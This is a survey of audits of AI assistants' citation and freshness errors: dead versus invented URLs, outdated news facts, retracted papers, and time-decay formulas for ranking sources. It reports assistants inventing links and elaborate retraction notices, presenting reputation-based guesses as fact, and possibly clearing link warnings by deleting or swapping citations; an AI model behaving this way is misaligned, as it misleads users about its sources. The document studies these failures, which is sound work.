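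## Audits of stale facts and broken citations in assistants

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) used the Wayback Machine to separate stale URLs from hallucinated ones in commercial assistants' answers (*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*).

Rao and colleagues used two sets of questions. The first, DRBench, has 100 research tasks in Chinese and English, for which other researchers had already collected reports from 23 systems. The team analysed ten of those systems, all from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. The second, ExpertQA, has 2,177 questions from specialists in 32 fields, which the team put to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. They report 53,090 URLs for DRBench and 168,021 for ExpertQA. The DRBench total probably covers all 23 systems, because the counts for the ten analysed add up to only 23,269.

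### Telling dead pages from invented ones

For each URL, the software first sent a HEAD request, which asks a server for a page's status without its contents. If the server refused that kind of request, the software asked for the full page. It counted a URL as dead if the connection failed, the request timed out, or the server returned an error code in the 400s or 500s other than 403 ("Forbidden"). Academic publishers often send a 403 to automated visitors even though people can open the page.

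The software then looked up each dead URL in the Wayback Machine, where a copy from any date was enough to class it as stale rather than hallucinated. Across the ten DRBench systems, 5% to 18% of URLs were dead and 3% to 13% counted as hallucinated. Six of the ten show the range:

| System | URLs | Dead | Stale | Classed as hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |
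| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 0% | 5.4% |

Four OpenAI models, including the last two in the table, had no stale links. Together they produced about 109 dead links, and the archive had no copy of any of them. If even twenty of those pages had been real, the archive should have held several, so these models were probably making addresses up. The look-up could also have missed real pages for a technical reason. For example, if the software had added a tracking tag to each address, the look-up might miss a page that the archive holds under the plain address.

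By contrast, about 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent were stale, which suggests that it found real pages through a partly outdated index.

The paper concludes that deep research agents hallucinate URLs more often than ordinary assistants with search, at 10.7% against 4.8%. But it tested only two such agents, and Gemini's agent produced nearly three quarters of their URLs. OpenAI's agent did better than six of the eight ordinary systems. Gemini's cited an average of 113 URLs per report, about 21 of which were dead.

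### Whether the hallucination rate is a lower bound

Rao and colleagues call their hallucination rates "conservative lower bounds". The same footnote concedes that a real page which the archive never copied will count as hallucinated, and that error makes the rate too high. If *c* is the share of real but dead pages that the archive holds, then:

stale = *c* × real dead pages

classed as hallucinated = invented pages + (1 − *c*) × real dead pages

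and therefore

invented pages = classed as hallucinated − stale × (1 − *c*) / *c*

This ignores the rare case in which the archive has saved an error page at an invented address. The Internet Archive's figures put *c* at about half for general web pages from 2013 to 2023. With that value, the invented share for Gemini's deep research agent falls from 13.3% to 8.1%. Pages that turn up in searches are probably better archived than average, so *c* may be higher for them. At 80%, the share would be 12.0%.

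If the archive holds 65% of the real pages that OpenAI's agent cited and that have since gone offline, then after the correction, all of the agent's dead links could have been real. The correction is zero for the four models with no stale links, whatever the archive's coverage.

The researchers base their case for a lower bound on other errors. They left out 403 responses, some of which may have come from dead pages. They also used a real browser to open 600 URLs that an automated check could not classify, and found that 11% were dead. But only 0.3% of the 403 responses in that sample were dead, so leaving them out hid very few dead links. The same test found that 52% of 65 URLs that had failed with a connection error belonged to working sites. The main audit counts connection errors as dead, which inflates its figures. The range of 3% to 13% is therefore best read as an estimate rather than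 a lower bound, and is more likely to be too high than too low for systems with many stale links.

### Differences between fields

In ExpertQA, 8.2% of URLs were dead, with rates from 5.4% for business questions to 11.4% for theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate varied more, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. GPT-5.1's healthcare rate was 7.1%, below its average of 8.5%, so Rao and colleagues overstate the pattern when they call healthcare "consistently problematic" for all three models.

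The paper does not divide the dead links in each field into stale and hallucinated. Most were probably stale, because the software took the ExpertQA URLs from the search tools' records rather than the text of the answers, and those records are unlikely to contain invented addresses. The researchers suggest that medical pages often disappear because guidelines change and health organisations rebuild their sites. If so, an assistant that discarded every source with a dead link would lose more sources on medical questions than on business ones.

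### Links that work but do not support the claim

A URL passes this audit if it loads, even if its content has changed or never supported the claim. The audit also misses other failures, such as a link to a journal page for a paper that has since been retracted. Rao and colleagues report that, on DRBench's own test of support, the cited page backed the claim in 78% of cases for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. OpenAI's agent therefore probably gave readers working links to pages that didn't support the claim more often than it gave them dead links.

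One reason may be that the model did not use the page. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wallat and colleagues, in which up to 57% of citations were "post-rationalized", meaning the model answered from memory and then attached a page that seemed to match. The page may then be current while the answer dates from the model's training.

### Checking links before answering

Rao and colleagues also released urlhealth, a short program that a model can run on its own citations. It sorts URLs into live, dead (a 404 error with an archived copy), likely hallucinated (a 404 error with no archived copy) and unknown (any other result). In a trial with 435 ExpertQA questions, three models could check their links and replace bad ones over several rounds. According to the paper, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for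 Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Those final rates do not match the paper's breakdown, in which dead and likely hallucinated links together make up 2.4% of GPT-5.1's URLs, 0.7% of Gemini's and 0.5% of Claude's. The breakdown may include links that a model proposed and later dropped, but that would not explain why Claude's figure is lower than the one in the text. The breakdown implies that the tool cut dead links by a factor of about seven to ten, rather than the 6 to 79 the paper gives, which is still a large improvement for such a simple check. The status of another 10% to 20% of the URLs remained unknown, largely because sites block automated visitors.

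GPT-5-nano, a smaller model that the researchers tried first, ran the tool's check but then proposed the same flagged URLs again. Forty-eight hallucinated URLs remained, some after 14 rounds of correction, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers did not work.

The trial measured only whether links worked. A model can clear a warning by deleting the citation or substituting any page that loads, and the paper does not report whether the new pages supported the claims. This matters mainly when the original URL is stale rather than hallucinated, because the missing page existed and may have been the best source. A dead link is only weak evidence against a claim. A tool like this can therefore act as a hidden penalty on older material, which linking to archived copies would avoid.

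Rao and colleagues also suggest preventing invented citations by letting a model cite only pages it has visited. ChatGPT may already work roughly this way, since the 2026 study of commercial questions found that it cited only pages its search had retrieved.

### Outdated facts

A citation checker cannot detect that an assistant has named the wrong pope, so someone has to grade the answers. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries did this for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters put 30 shared questions, plus some of their own, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They graded more than 3,000 answers. The main figures come from the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

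The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, against 15% to 24% for the other three assistants. Without Gemini, the overall sourcing figure would fall from 31% to about 18%. The broadcasters began each question by asking the assistant to use their own material where possible, and the EBU suspects that this led Gemini to name them as sources without linking to them. People seldom phrase questions that way, so ordinary users may have seen fewer such errors.

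Outdated information was one of the most common inaccuracies, though the EBU does not give a separate count. In late May, five weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told a broadcaster that he was the current pope. ChatGPT also named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after both had left office.

Some of these errors did not come from old pages. Copilot called Francis the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer, citing a Wikipedia article that had evidently been updated. ChatGPT cited Wikipedia's article on the Finnish broadcaster Yle, which does not mention the pope. Gemini described Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility while citing a White House page that had the correct information. In all three cases, the outdated fact probably came from the model's training, so giving old pages less weight would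 not have helped.

In other cases the source itself was too old. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", based on a BBC article from 2006. When asked what NATO does, it relied on a 2022 video about the alliance's first meeting after Russia invaded Ukraine. A rule limiting the age of sources would have caught both errors. A rule about valid time would be more precise, because a statement that a trial is underway goes out of date within a few years, while an explanation of how bird flu spreads may stay accurate for longer.

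Sources can become outdated within days. Of the answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, 47% had a significant problem other than sourcing. Several assistants mentioned a US Geological Survey figure of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths. It came from a forecast made right after the earthquake, which gave that range a 35% probability. Yle's journalists observed that assistants often combine articles from different dates into one account.

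Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* describes a July 2026 test that focused on facts of this kind. Its author asked 15 assistants 50 questions in German and English. The answers to 44 had recently changed, and the other six questions were controls. The assistants gave 242 outdated or wrong answers about the changed facts and none in 195 answers to the control questions. The article's 16% error rate is based on all 1,500 answers, including controls. For the changed facts alone, the rate was about 18%.

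Claude made no errors, ChatGPT made 8 in 100 answers, Gemini 16 and Copilot 52. The author attributes the differences to how consistently each assistant searched, although Copilot visibly ran searches and still made the most errors. This is one person's test for a search-marketing site, and the author describes the counts as directional. Six controls are also too few to show that assistants never invent a change.

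Some of the wrong answers carried a current date. Qwen gave the iPhone 16 as Apple's latest series "as of July 2026" (in German), ten months after the iPhone 17 came out. Mistral gave €49 as the 2026 price of a German rail pass that had cost €63 since the start of the year. An "as of" date is useful only if it comes from the source, but these answers seem to have used the current date instead.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* also found, in autumn 2026, that leading chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in policy. The British fact-checking charity asked the chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks, and many of the answers were reliable. The chatbots also gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, an error that adjusting for a source's age would not correct.

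### Satire, opinion and missing context

The EBU's graders also found assistants using satire as a factual source. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted one of the broadcaster's own comic segments as evidence that he had. It linked the quotation to a Telegraph video that contained none of the material. Perplexity used a satirical column to explain why people hate Tesla, and told the user that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla could provoke hostility.

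Judging the publisher would not have prevented these errors, because Radio France published its joke itself, on a service that also carries reliable news. An assistant would need to identify what kind of programme the segment came from.

Assistants similarly repeated opinions without saying whose they were. Copilot told the Czech broadcaster ČRo that NATO membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history. Its source was an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra, but it didn't attribute the view to him. The graders found significant problems of this type in 6% of answers.

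Missing context was more common. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough data to study only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. ChatGPT's answer therefore implied a share of about 11%, when the share among the events studied was 86%. In another answer, Copilot cited an article about a radio debate on Chinese exports but reported only one of the two sides.

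The answers do not show where the context was lost. The search may have given the model a passage without the sentence about the 29 events, or the model may have received that sentence and left it out. Retrieving longer passages would fix only the first problem.

The graders judged how assistants handled work by the graders' own employers, and some may have been stricter than others. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters. The individual examples are more reliable than the percentages because anyone can check an answer against its source.

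### Copies cited instead of originals

In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025), Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether assistants could trace a quotation to its source. They gave eight search tools excerpts from 200 articles by 20 publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and URL. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in its first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly.

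Even when a tool identified the right article, it sometimes linked to a copy on Yahoo News or AOL. Perplexity Pro cited syndicated copies, republished by other sites under licence, for three of ten Texas Tribune articles, although Perplexity had a partnership with the newspaper. The free version cited an unofficial copy of another Tribune article. The study gives examples but no total, so it does not show how common the practice was.

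Blocking a crawler can make an assistant more likely to cite a copy of an article rather than the original. USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler, and ChatGPT cited a USA Today article on Yahoo News. Search Engine Journal reports that in the Tow Center's earlier test, ChatGPT linked to an unauthorised copy of an article from The New York Times, which also blocked OpenAI's crawler. In the same test, it cited a syndicated copy of an MIT Technology Review article, although that magazine allowed the crawler.

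A licensed copy usually has the original text, a date and the publisher's name, so an assistant has little reason to trust it less on the day it appears. The risk grows with time because a correction to the original may never reach the copy, as with the Cwmbran roundabout story. An unauthorised copy may also lack the date and author. An assistant should cite the original when it can find it, and should not count five copies of one article as five sources that agree.

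In the test, 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages. The articles were easy to find online, so link rot can explain few of these errors, and Grok probably produced fake or garbled addresses. The EBU also found made-up links, some to broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers who followed a made-up link on a polarising topic might think NRK had quietly removed a story.

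Many readers will never see the error page because they don't click the link. In another article, Columbia Journalism Review reports that participants in a study of AI users scanned citations for names such as CNN to judge credibility quickly, often without clicking. An invented link to a well-known outlet is as persuasive as a real one to readers who don't open it.

### Newer models

All three audits tested models that newer ones have since replaced. The EBU's answers from ChatGPT and Gemini came from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the Tow Center tested Grok 2 and a beta version of Grok 3. Even the most recent models in Rao and colleagues' audit, such as GPT-5.1, date from 2025.

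Assistants showed signs of improvement by mid-2025. In the BBC's part of the study, 37% of answers had significant problems, down from 51% in a similar test the BBC ran in December 2024. For accuracy alone, the drop was smaller, from 31% to 25%. The comparison is rough because the first round used paid versions of several assistants and the second used free ones.

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a larger test of newer systems. Over two weeks in February 2026, researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's reporting from six BBC regional services. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%. These figures aren't comparable with the EBU's 45%, which also counts answers that may have been factually right but had poor sourcing or missing context. Multiple choice also makes the task easier.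 Accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points when the researchers let the chatbots answer freely.

The researchers sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had failed to find a relevant page, and in another 32.7%, it had answered from a page on the same subject that gave different facts. For example, BBC Hindi had reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but one chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10% to 12%, and answered 10%. Average accuracy in Hindi was 79.3%, against 89% to 91% in the other five services. When a chatbot found the right page, it almost always gave the right answer. A better rule for weighing sources by age can therefore do little to prevent many of these errors.

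The chatbots did much worse when the question contained a mistake. This matters for outdated facts because someone who has not heard that a club has dismissed its coach may ask how long his contract runs. For four days, the researchers inserted one subtle error into each question about the United States and Canada. Grok 4 answered 70% correctly and GPT-5 answered 19%. Noticing the error did not always lead to a correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered 55% of the questions correctly.

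## Audits with retracted scientific papers

The journalists who graded news answers had to judge, case by case, whether a source was too old or the assistant had misread it. Audits with retracted scientific papers require less judgement. A journal that retracts a paper withdraws it from the scientific record, usually because someone found errors or misconduct after publication. The text stays the same, but the paper's status changes on a known date, and the journal publishes a notice of the change.

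In 2021, *Breast Cancer Research* published a study of the drug tamoxifen and cancer that spreads to the brain. The journal retracted it on 12 May 2025. According to *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, a post from the library of the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre, the publisher and the medical index PubMed both listed the study's status correctly. An assistant could fairly cite the study without a warning on 11 May but not on 13 May, although a passage from its results section read the same on both days. Chauhan (2026) writes in *Dead Science Walking* that a system cannot give retracted evidence less weight if the retraction is missing from its context.

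A retracted paper's findings can still be true. In Khedkar's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, Jodi Schneider, who studies citations of retracted papers, says this may be the case when a paper is retracted for plagiarism. These audits therefore measure whether an assistant reports a paper's status, which is slightly different from whether its answer is correct.

### Nine free tools and fifteen papers

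*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested the free versions of nine tools between June and September 2025. Six were general assistants, and three (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) specialise in scientific literature. The researchers used fifteen retracted papers, thirteen of them medical. Ten were the most cited retracted papers, and journals had retracted the other five around 23 May 2025. The most cited include Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper suggesting a link between childhood vaccines and autism, and a 2020 study of hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19.

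For each paper, the researchers asked five questions in one chat. They asked for an overview of publications on the paper's keywords, then a list of relevant articles, then a summary of the paper itself. Finally, they asked whether the paper had been retracted, and why. They asked every question twice and marked each answer right or wrong. An answer that called a paper "controversial" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong.

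| Tool | Papers with all five answers right (of 15) | Retracted papers in overviews without a warning (of 15) | Marks that changed on repetition (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |

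No tool reliably excluded or flagged the retracted papers. A tool with a zero in the first column may still have answered some questions correctly, because one wrong answer out of five was enough to spoil the score. But the research tools also included retracted papers in their overviews at least as often as any general assistant did. Labenbacher and colleagues separately analysed OpenEvidence, a tool for health professionals, which got everything right for 2 of 13 papers. They suspect that several research tools rely on databases that are not regularly synchronised with PubMed.

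The overview column overrates tools that search badly, because a tool that never finds the retracted paper gets the same mark as one that finds it, notices the retraction and leaves it out. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) took 93 retracted papers on stem cells and asked three models which study had reached each paper's conclusion. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in about 46. Grok 3 used retracted papers 69 times and mentioned the retraction 32 times. DeepSeek-V3 used only one, but this doesn't show caution, because it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers.

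Labenbacher and colleagues later added a control group of valid papers, which the tools found in up to 90% of cases. This control used newer versions of the tools, so it does not measure how often the original versions missed a paper by accident. Fifteen papers are also too few to rank the general assistants reliably. The results do not cover paid versions, and companies have since replaced most of the models.

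The problem persists in newer models. McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. ChatGPT called one study "the most directly relevant" without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in April 2017. When they asked for a trustworthy article on a question in immunology, ChatGPT recommended a 2015 paper that its journal had retracted in July 2024 for falsified data. These two examples, from October 2026, were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate.

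### What models know without searching

Labenbacher and colleagues could not tell whether a tool had failed to retrieve a retraction or had retrieved it but not used it. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested whether models could identify retracted papers without searching. Three models with downloadable weights, running offline, received the titles and abstracts of 161 papers that journals had retracted before October 2023. All three had training data from well after that date, and the papers had attracted a lot of attention online, which should have made the test easier.

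GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. All three recognised 14 of the same papers, compared with 0.5 expected by chance, so the training data evidently contained information about some of the retractions. But even when a model correctly reported a retraction, it usually gave the wrong reasons for it.

The prompt may have lowered these scores. It told the models to answer from the title and abstract, and many of the wrong answers explained that neither indicated a retraction.

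Thelwall also checked for false alarms, using 34,070 valid articles from eight journals published by MDPI. Given the full texts, the models falsely reported 55 retractions, 40 from GPT OSS and 15 from Gemma. That is 0.11% of the usable answers, but nearly half of all the answers were missing or in the wrong format. With only titles and abstracts, there were 28 false reports. Some came with elaborate invented retraction notices, including one that listed the articles a paper had supposedly plagiarized.

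When retractions are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose 200 papers in a collection of 100,000 are retracted. At the rates Thelwall measured with titles and abstracts, a model would flag about 30 of the 200 and about 57 valid papers, so only about one flag in three would be right. It is therefore better to look up a flagged paper than to discard it because of the flag alone.

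Judging papers by their content does not work well here either. A model can identify advice to eat glue as wrong, but most retracted papers got past reviewers who knew the subject. When Thelwall asked the same models whether valid articles contained "clear errors" in their methods, the answer was yes for between 58% and nearly 100% of articles, depending on the model and journal, so a system that discounted papers on that basis would discount most of the valid articles too.

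### Earlier tests of chatbots

Older models did no better. In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall et al. (2025) asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess the quality of 217 papers that journals had retracted or critics had questioned, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 papers received relatively high scores. The researchers left retraction out of the prompt because they thought ordinary users would not ask about it.

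In a follow-up, Thelwall and colleagues took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two thirds of the answers were positive. According to Khedkar, the model called a claim false in only 1% of cases.

Chatbots often fail to identify retracted papers even when asked directly. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a 2025 test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else. Another 50 were Boldt papers that had not been retracted, and 32 were by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly reported almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5%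 of the papers by others.

The difference suggests that the chatbots were partly guessing from the author's reputation. Reputation is a sensible reason to check a paper, but the chatbots presented the guess as a fact about the paper. When the researchers retested seven of the chatbots three months later, some answers instead called a paper "worth double-checking", which is more honest but leaves the user to check it.

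### Checking a paper's status online

Thelwall concludes that models can hardly distinguish retracted papers from valid ones "unless they are allowed to, and do, check online". The three models tested had no online access, so Thelwall inferred the benefit of checking rather than measuring it. Small tests of tools that do search support the inference, with some complications.

In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes testing research tools on a 2020 paper whose retraction in 2021 had attracted almost no discussion beyond one post on Retraction Watch. The deep research agents from OpenAI and Google found that post and mentioned the retraction. Ai2 Scholar QA summarised the paper without a warning, though it had flagged a more famous retraction in an earlier test. Undermind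 had missed the famous retraction but caught this one because its record for the paper had "RETRACTED" in the title.

Thelwall's collection of valid articles accidentally included three retracted ones with the same word in their titles. When given the full texts, the models reported the retraction in eight of nine cases. They could use the retraction status when it was in the text provided and the question was about retraction.

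Assistants may ignore a retraction unless the user asks about it. Tay uploaded a PDF with a large "RETRACTED" stamp to ChatGPT, running the o3 model, and to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked for a summary. Neither warned about the retraction. Some academic tools also retrieved a record correctly flagged as retracted, then left the flag out of their answer. Tay recommends that ordinary software add the word "retracted" to the citation, so that the warning does not depend on the language model.

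MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) offers the clearest sign that better retraction data helps. In June 2025, the magazine asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without noting the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, including the Retraction Watch database, and in August it cited five of the same papers. Other changes to the product may have contributed to the drop.

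It also leaves five papers. Ivan Oransky, who cofounded Retraction Watch, avoids calling its database comprehensive, because accuracy requires people to enter the records by hand. Publishers label retractions in different ways, and researchers leave copies of papers on preprint servers and personal websites, where a retraction notice may never be added. An assistant that finds one of these copies has to identify the published paper before it can look up the paper's status. Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, distributes the Retraction Watch records in machine-readable form, so the lookup is easy once the paper is identified.

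An assistant should treat a retracted paper differently depending on the question. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that research tools leave such papers out by default or mark them clearly, but that general assistants keep them available with a warning. An assistant that filtered out Wakefield's paper would give a worse answer to someone who asks how the vaccine scare began.

### Why age is a poor substitute

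Unlike a superseded fact, a retracted paper was usually flawed when it was published, but the time it takes people to find the flaws varies widely. In Retraction Watch's *Top 10 most highly cited retracted papers* (2026), the gap between publication and retraction ranges from about two years, for a 2005 paper on the protein visfatin, to 22 years, for a 2002 paper on stem cells.

An age limit would have been a poor filter for the fifteen retracted papers in the test by Labenbacher and colleagues. In May 2025, a rule excluding papers more than five years old would have let six of them through, including all five of the recent retractions. One of these was a November 2024 study of burnout among healthcare workers, which its journal retracted after about six months. An assistant that preferred newer papers would have ranked it above sound burnout studies from ten years earlier. The age limit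 would have removed the other nine retracted papers, but also every valid paper from before May 2020.

Citation counts would not have helped either. Wakefield's paper was cited 643 times before its retraction and 1,154 times after. Many of the later citations may be criticisms, but they would still raise the paper in a ranking based only on citation counts.

Looking up a paper's status shows directly whether it has been retracted, so an assistant can still give a sound paper from 1998 full weight. However, a clean record is weaker evidence for a new paper than for an old one, because critics have had less time to examine it. Six of the ten papers on Retraction Watch's list of the most-cited retracted papers stood for more than a decade before their journals withdrew them. Those are extreme cases, since a paper that stands for longer has more time to collect citations, but they show how long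 a lookup can fail to flag a flawed paper.

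## When the age of a page should lower its weight

When a directory's entry about a football coach goes out of date, nobody publishes a notice that software can look up, the way a journal does when it retracts a paper. Unless an assistant finds a newer page that contradicts the entry, it has to estimate the chance that the entry is still correct, and the page's age is one of the few clues it has.

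### The chance that a claim still holds

Suppose that a page stated a fact correctly and that facts of this kind change at a constant average rate of *r* times a year. The probability that the fact has not changed *t* years later is

P(still valid) = exp(−*rt*)

Three examples, with rates invented for illustration, show what this means for a page that is three years old.

A club that replaces its coach every two years on average has *r* = 0.5. The probability that a three-year-old page still names the right coach is exp(−1.5), or about 0.22.

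For the melting point of gold, *r* is practically zero. Even if scientists revised the accepted figure once every thousand years, the three-year-old page would still be right with probability 0.997.

The third example is a tax threshold that a government raises every 1 January. A three-year-old page is certainly wrong, and the formula with *r* = 1 gives it 0.05, which is close to the correct value of 0. But the formula does badly on younger pages. On 3 January, a page from 20 December is two weeks old and already wrong, yet the formula gives it 0.96. On 15 December, a page from 2 January is over eleven months old and still right, but the formula gives it 0.39. An assistant needs to know the date of the change to judge these pages, because their age is little help.

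In all three examples, *t* should be the time since somebody last checked the claim, which may be longer than the time since the page's last edit. The formula also assumes that the page was right when it was published, so no value of *r* will correct for a joke about glue.

### Where a constant rate fails

As with the tax threshold, the holder of an elected office with a fixed term is unlikely to change in most months and quite likely to change on one known day. Replacing *rt* in the formula with the expected number of changes between the page's date and today allows for this. A page from the day before a handover then loses most of its weight overnight, while one from the day after may keep nearly all of it for years.

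Facts that don't change on a schedule also change at rates too different for a single rate to describe them all. *LiveSearch* (2026) asked the same 109 financial questions on three consecutive days in September 2026. Between the first and second days, 67 answers changed, and between the second and third, 69 did. Thirty-three answers stayed the same on all three days, but only about 15 would have if every answer had been equally likely to change. Some answers must therefore change almost daily and others much less often.

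Four answers changed on the second day and returned to their original value on the third, so a two-day-old page was right again. The formula exp(−*rt*) doesn't account for such reversals. If a fact switches back and forth between two values at rate *r*, the probability that the original value holds after *t* years is ½(1 + exp(−2*rt*)). With *r* = 0.5 and *t* = 3, this probability is 0.52, whereas exp(−*rt*) gives 0.22. Under this model, an old page about which of two parties governs a city always has at least a 50% chance of being right.

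*Not All Memories Age the Same* (Karhade, 2026) measured how long statements in 107 Wikipedia articles lasted before a later revision gave a sufficiently different value. The articles' category labels were never replaced, the fields in their summary boxes lasted a median of ten years, and their opening sentences lasted 43 days. Much of the turnover in opening sentences was probably rewording. The software judged change by comparing the meaning of two texts numerically, so it could count a new opening sentence in the article on the speed of light as a change even though the speed itself had stayed the same.

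Karhade fitted the lifetimes with a Weibull curve, exp(−(*t*/τ)^κ), in which τ sets the time scale and κ the shape. If κ is 1, the rate of change is constant. If κ is below 1, a value becomes less likely to change the longer it has lasted, and above 1 it becomes more likely to. On Wikipedia, κ was between 0.17 and 0.70.

This does not necessarily mean that individual facts become more stable with age. Suppose half of a group of facts change twice a year on average and the other half once a decade. At first, the average rate is 1.05 changes a year. Most of the facts still unchanged after a year are slow ones, so the average rate among them is only 0.35. If a ranking system first sorted facts by kind, a constant rate might fit each kind reasonably well.

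### How ranking formulas use dates

Search engineers were putting such curves into ranking formulas long before chatbots. In *Time-Based Language Models* (2003), Li and Croft multiplied each document's relevance score by λ exp(−λ(*T*_C − *T*_D)), where *T*_D is the document's date and *T*_C the newest date in the collection, both in months. The best values of λ were 0.01 for one kind of retrieval model and 0.02 for another, which correspond to half-lives of about six and three years. Li and Croft chose these values because they produced good rankings, so the values are not estimates of how long facts last. They applied the formula only to "recency queries", for which very recent documents were the most useful, and identified 36 of these among 100 test queries.

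*It's About Time* (Gade and Jetcheva, 2024) describes TempRALM, a system that adds a time score to each page's relevance score instead of multiplying the two. It calculates the time score by dividing a constant by the page's age, then rescaling the result to the same average and spread as the relevance scores. It excludes pages dated after the question. The time score drops very steeply at first and then barely changes. With a constant of 1, pages that are 1, 100 and 1,000 days old get raw scores of 1, 0.01 and 0.001, and after rescaling, the two older pages' time scores are nearly tied. The rule therefore suits questions about yesterday's tennis final better than questions about a coach, where the difference between three months and three years matters.

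*MRAG* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that separates the subject of a question from its time constraint, such as "as of 6 May 2021". The system scores individual sentences on both and multiplies the scores. Because the time score depends on the date in the question, a sentence about an appointment in July 2019 can be the best evidence for who held the post in May 2021.

Multiplying relevance by validity fits the validity model better than adding them. If the two are independent, their product is the probability that a page is both relevant and valid. With addition, freshness can make up for a page being off the subject. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) uses 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × 0.5^(age/14 days) by default. An old page with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.56, and a brand-new page with a similarity of 0.60 scores 0.72. An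 and colleagues found that TempRALM ranked evidence for unchanging facts much worse than an ordinary reranker did, while MRAG lost little.

Addition has the advantage of limiting how much weight an old page can lose. With multiplication, a very small time score removes the page from consideration, so the shape of the curve matters a great deal. The table compares two curves that halve a page's weight after one year, an exponential curve and the Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve 2^(−(days/365)²). The last two columns give Li and Croft's slower curve and a straight line that reaches zero after ten years. *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* (2026) uses the straight line for questions about the present.

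| Age of page | Exponential, one-year half-life | Gaussian, one-year half-life | Li and Croft, λ = 0.01 | Straight line over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 1 year | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 2 years | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 5 years | 0.03 | 0.00000003 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

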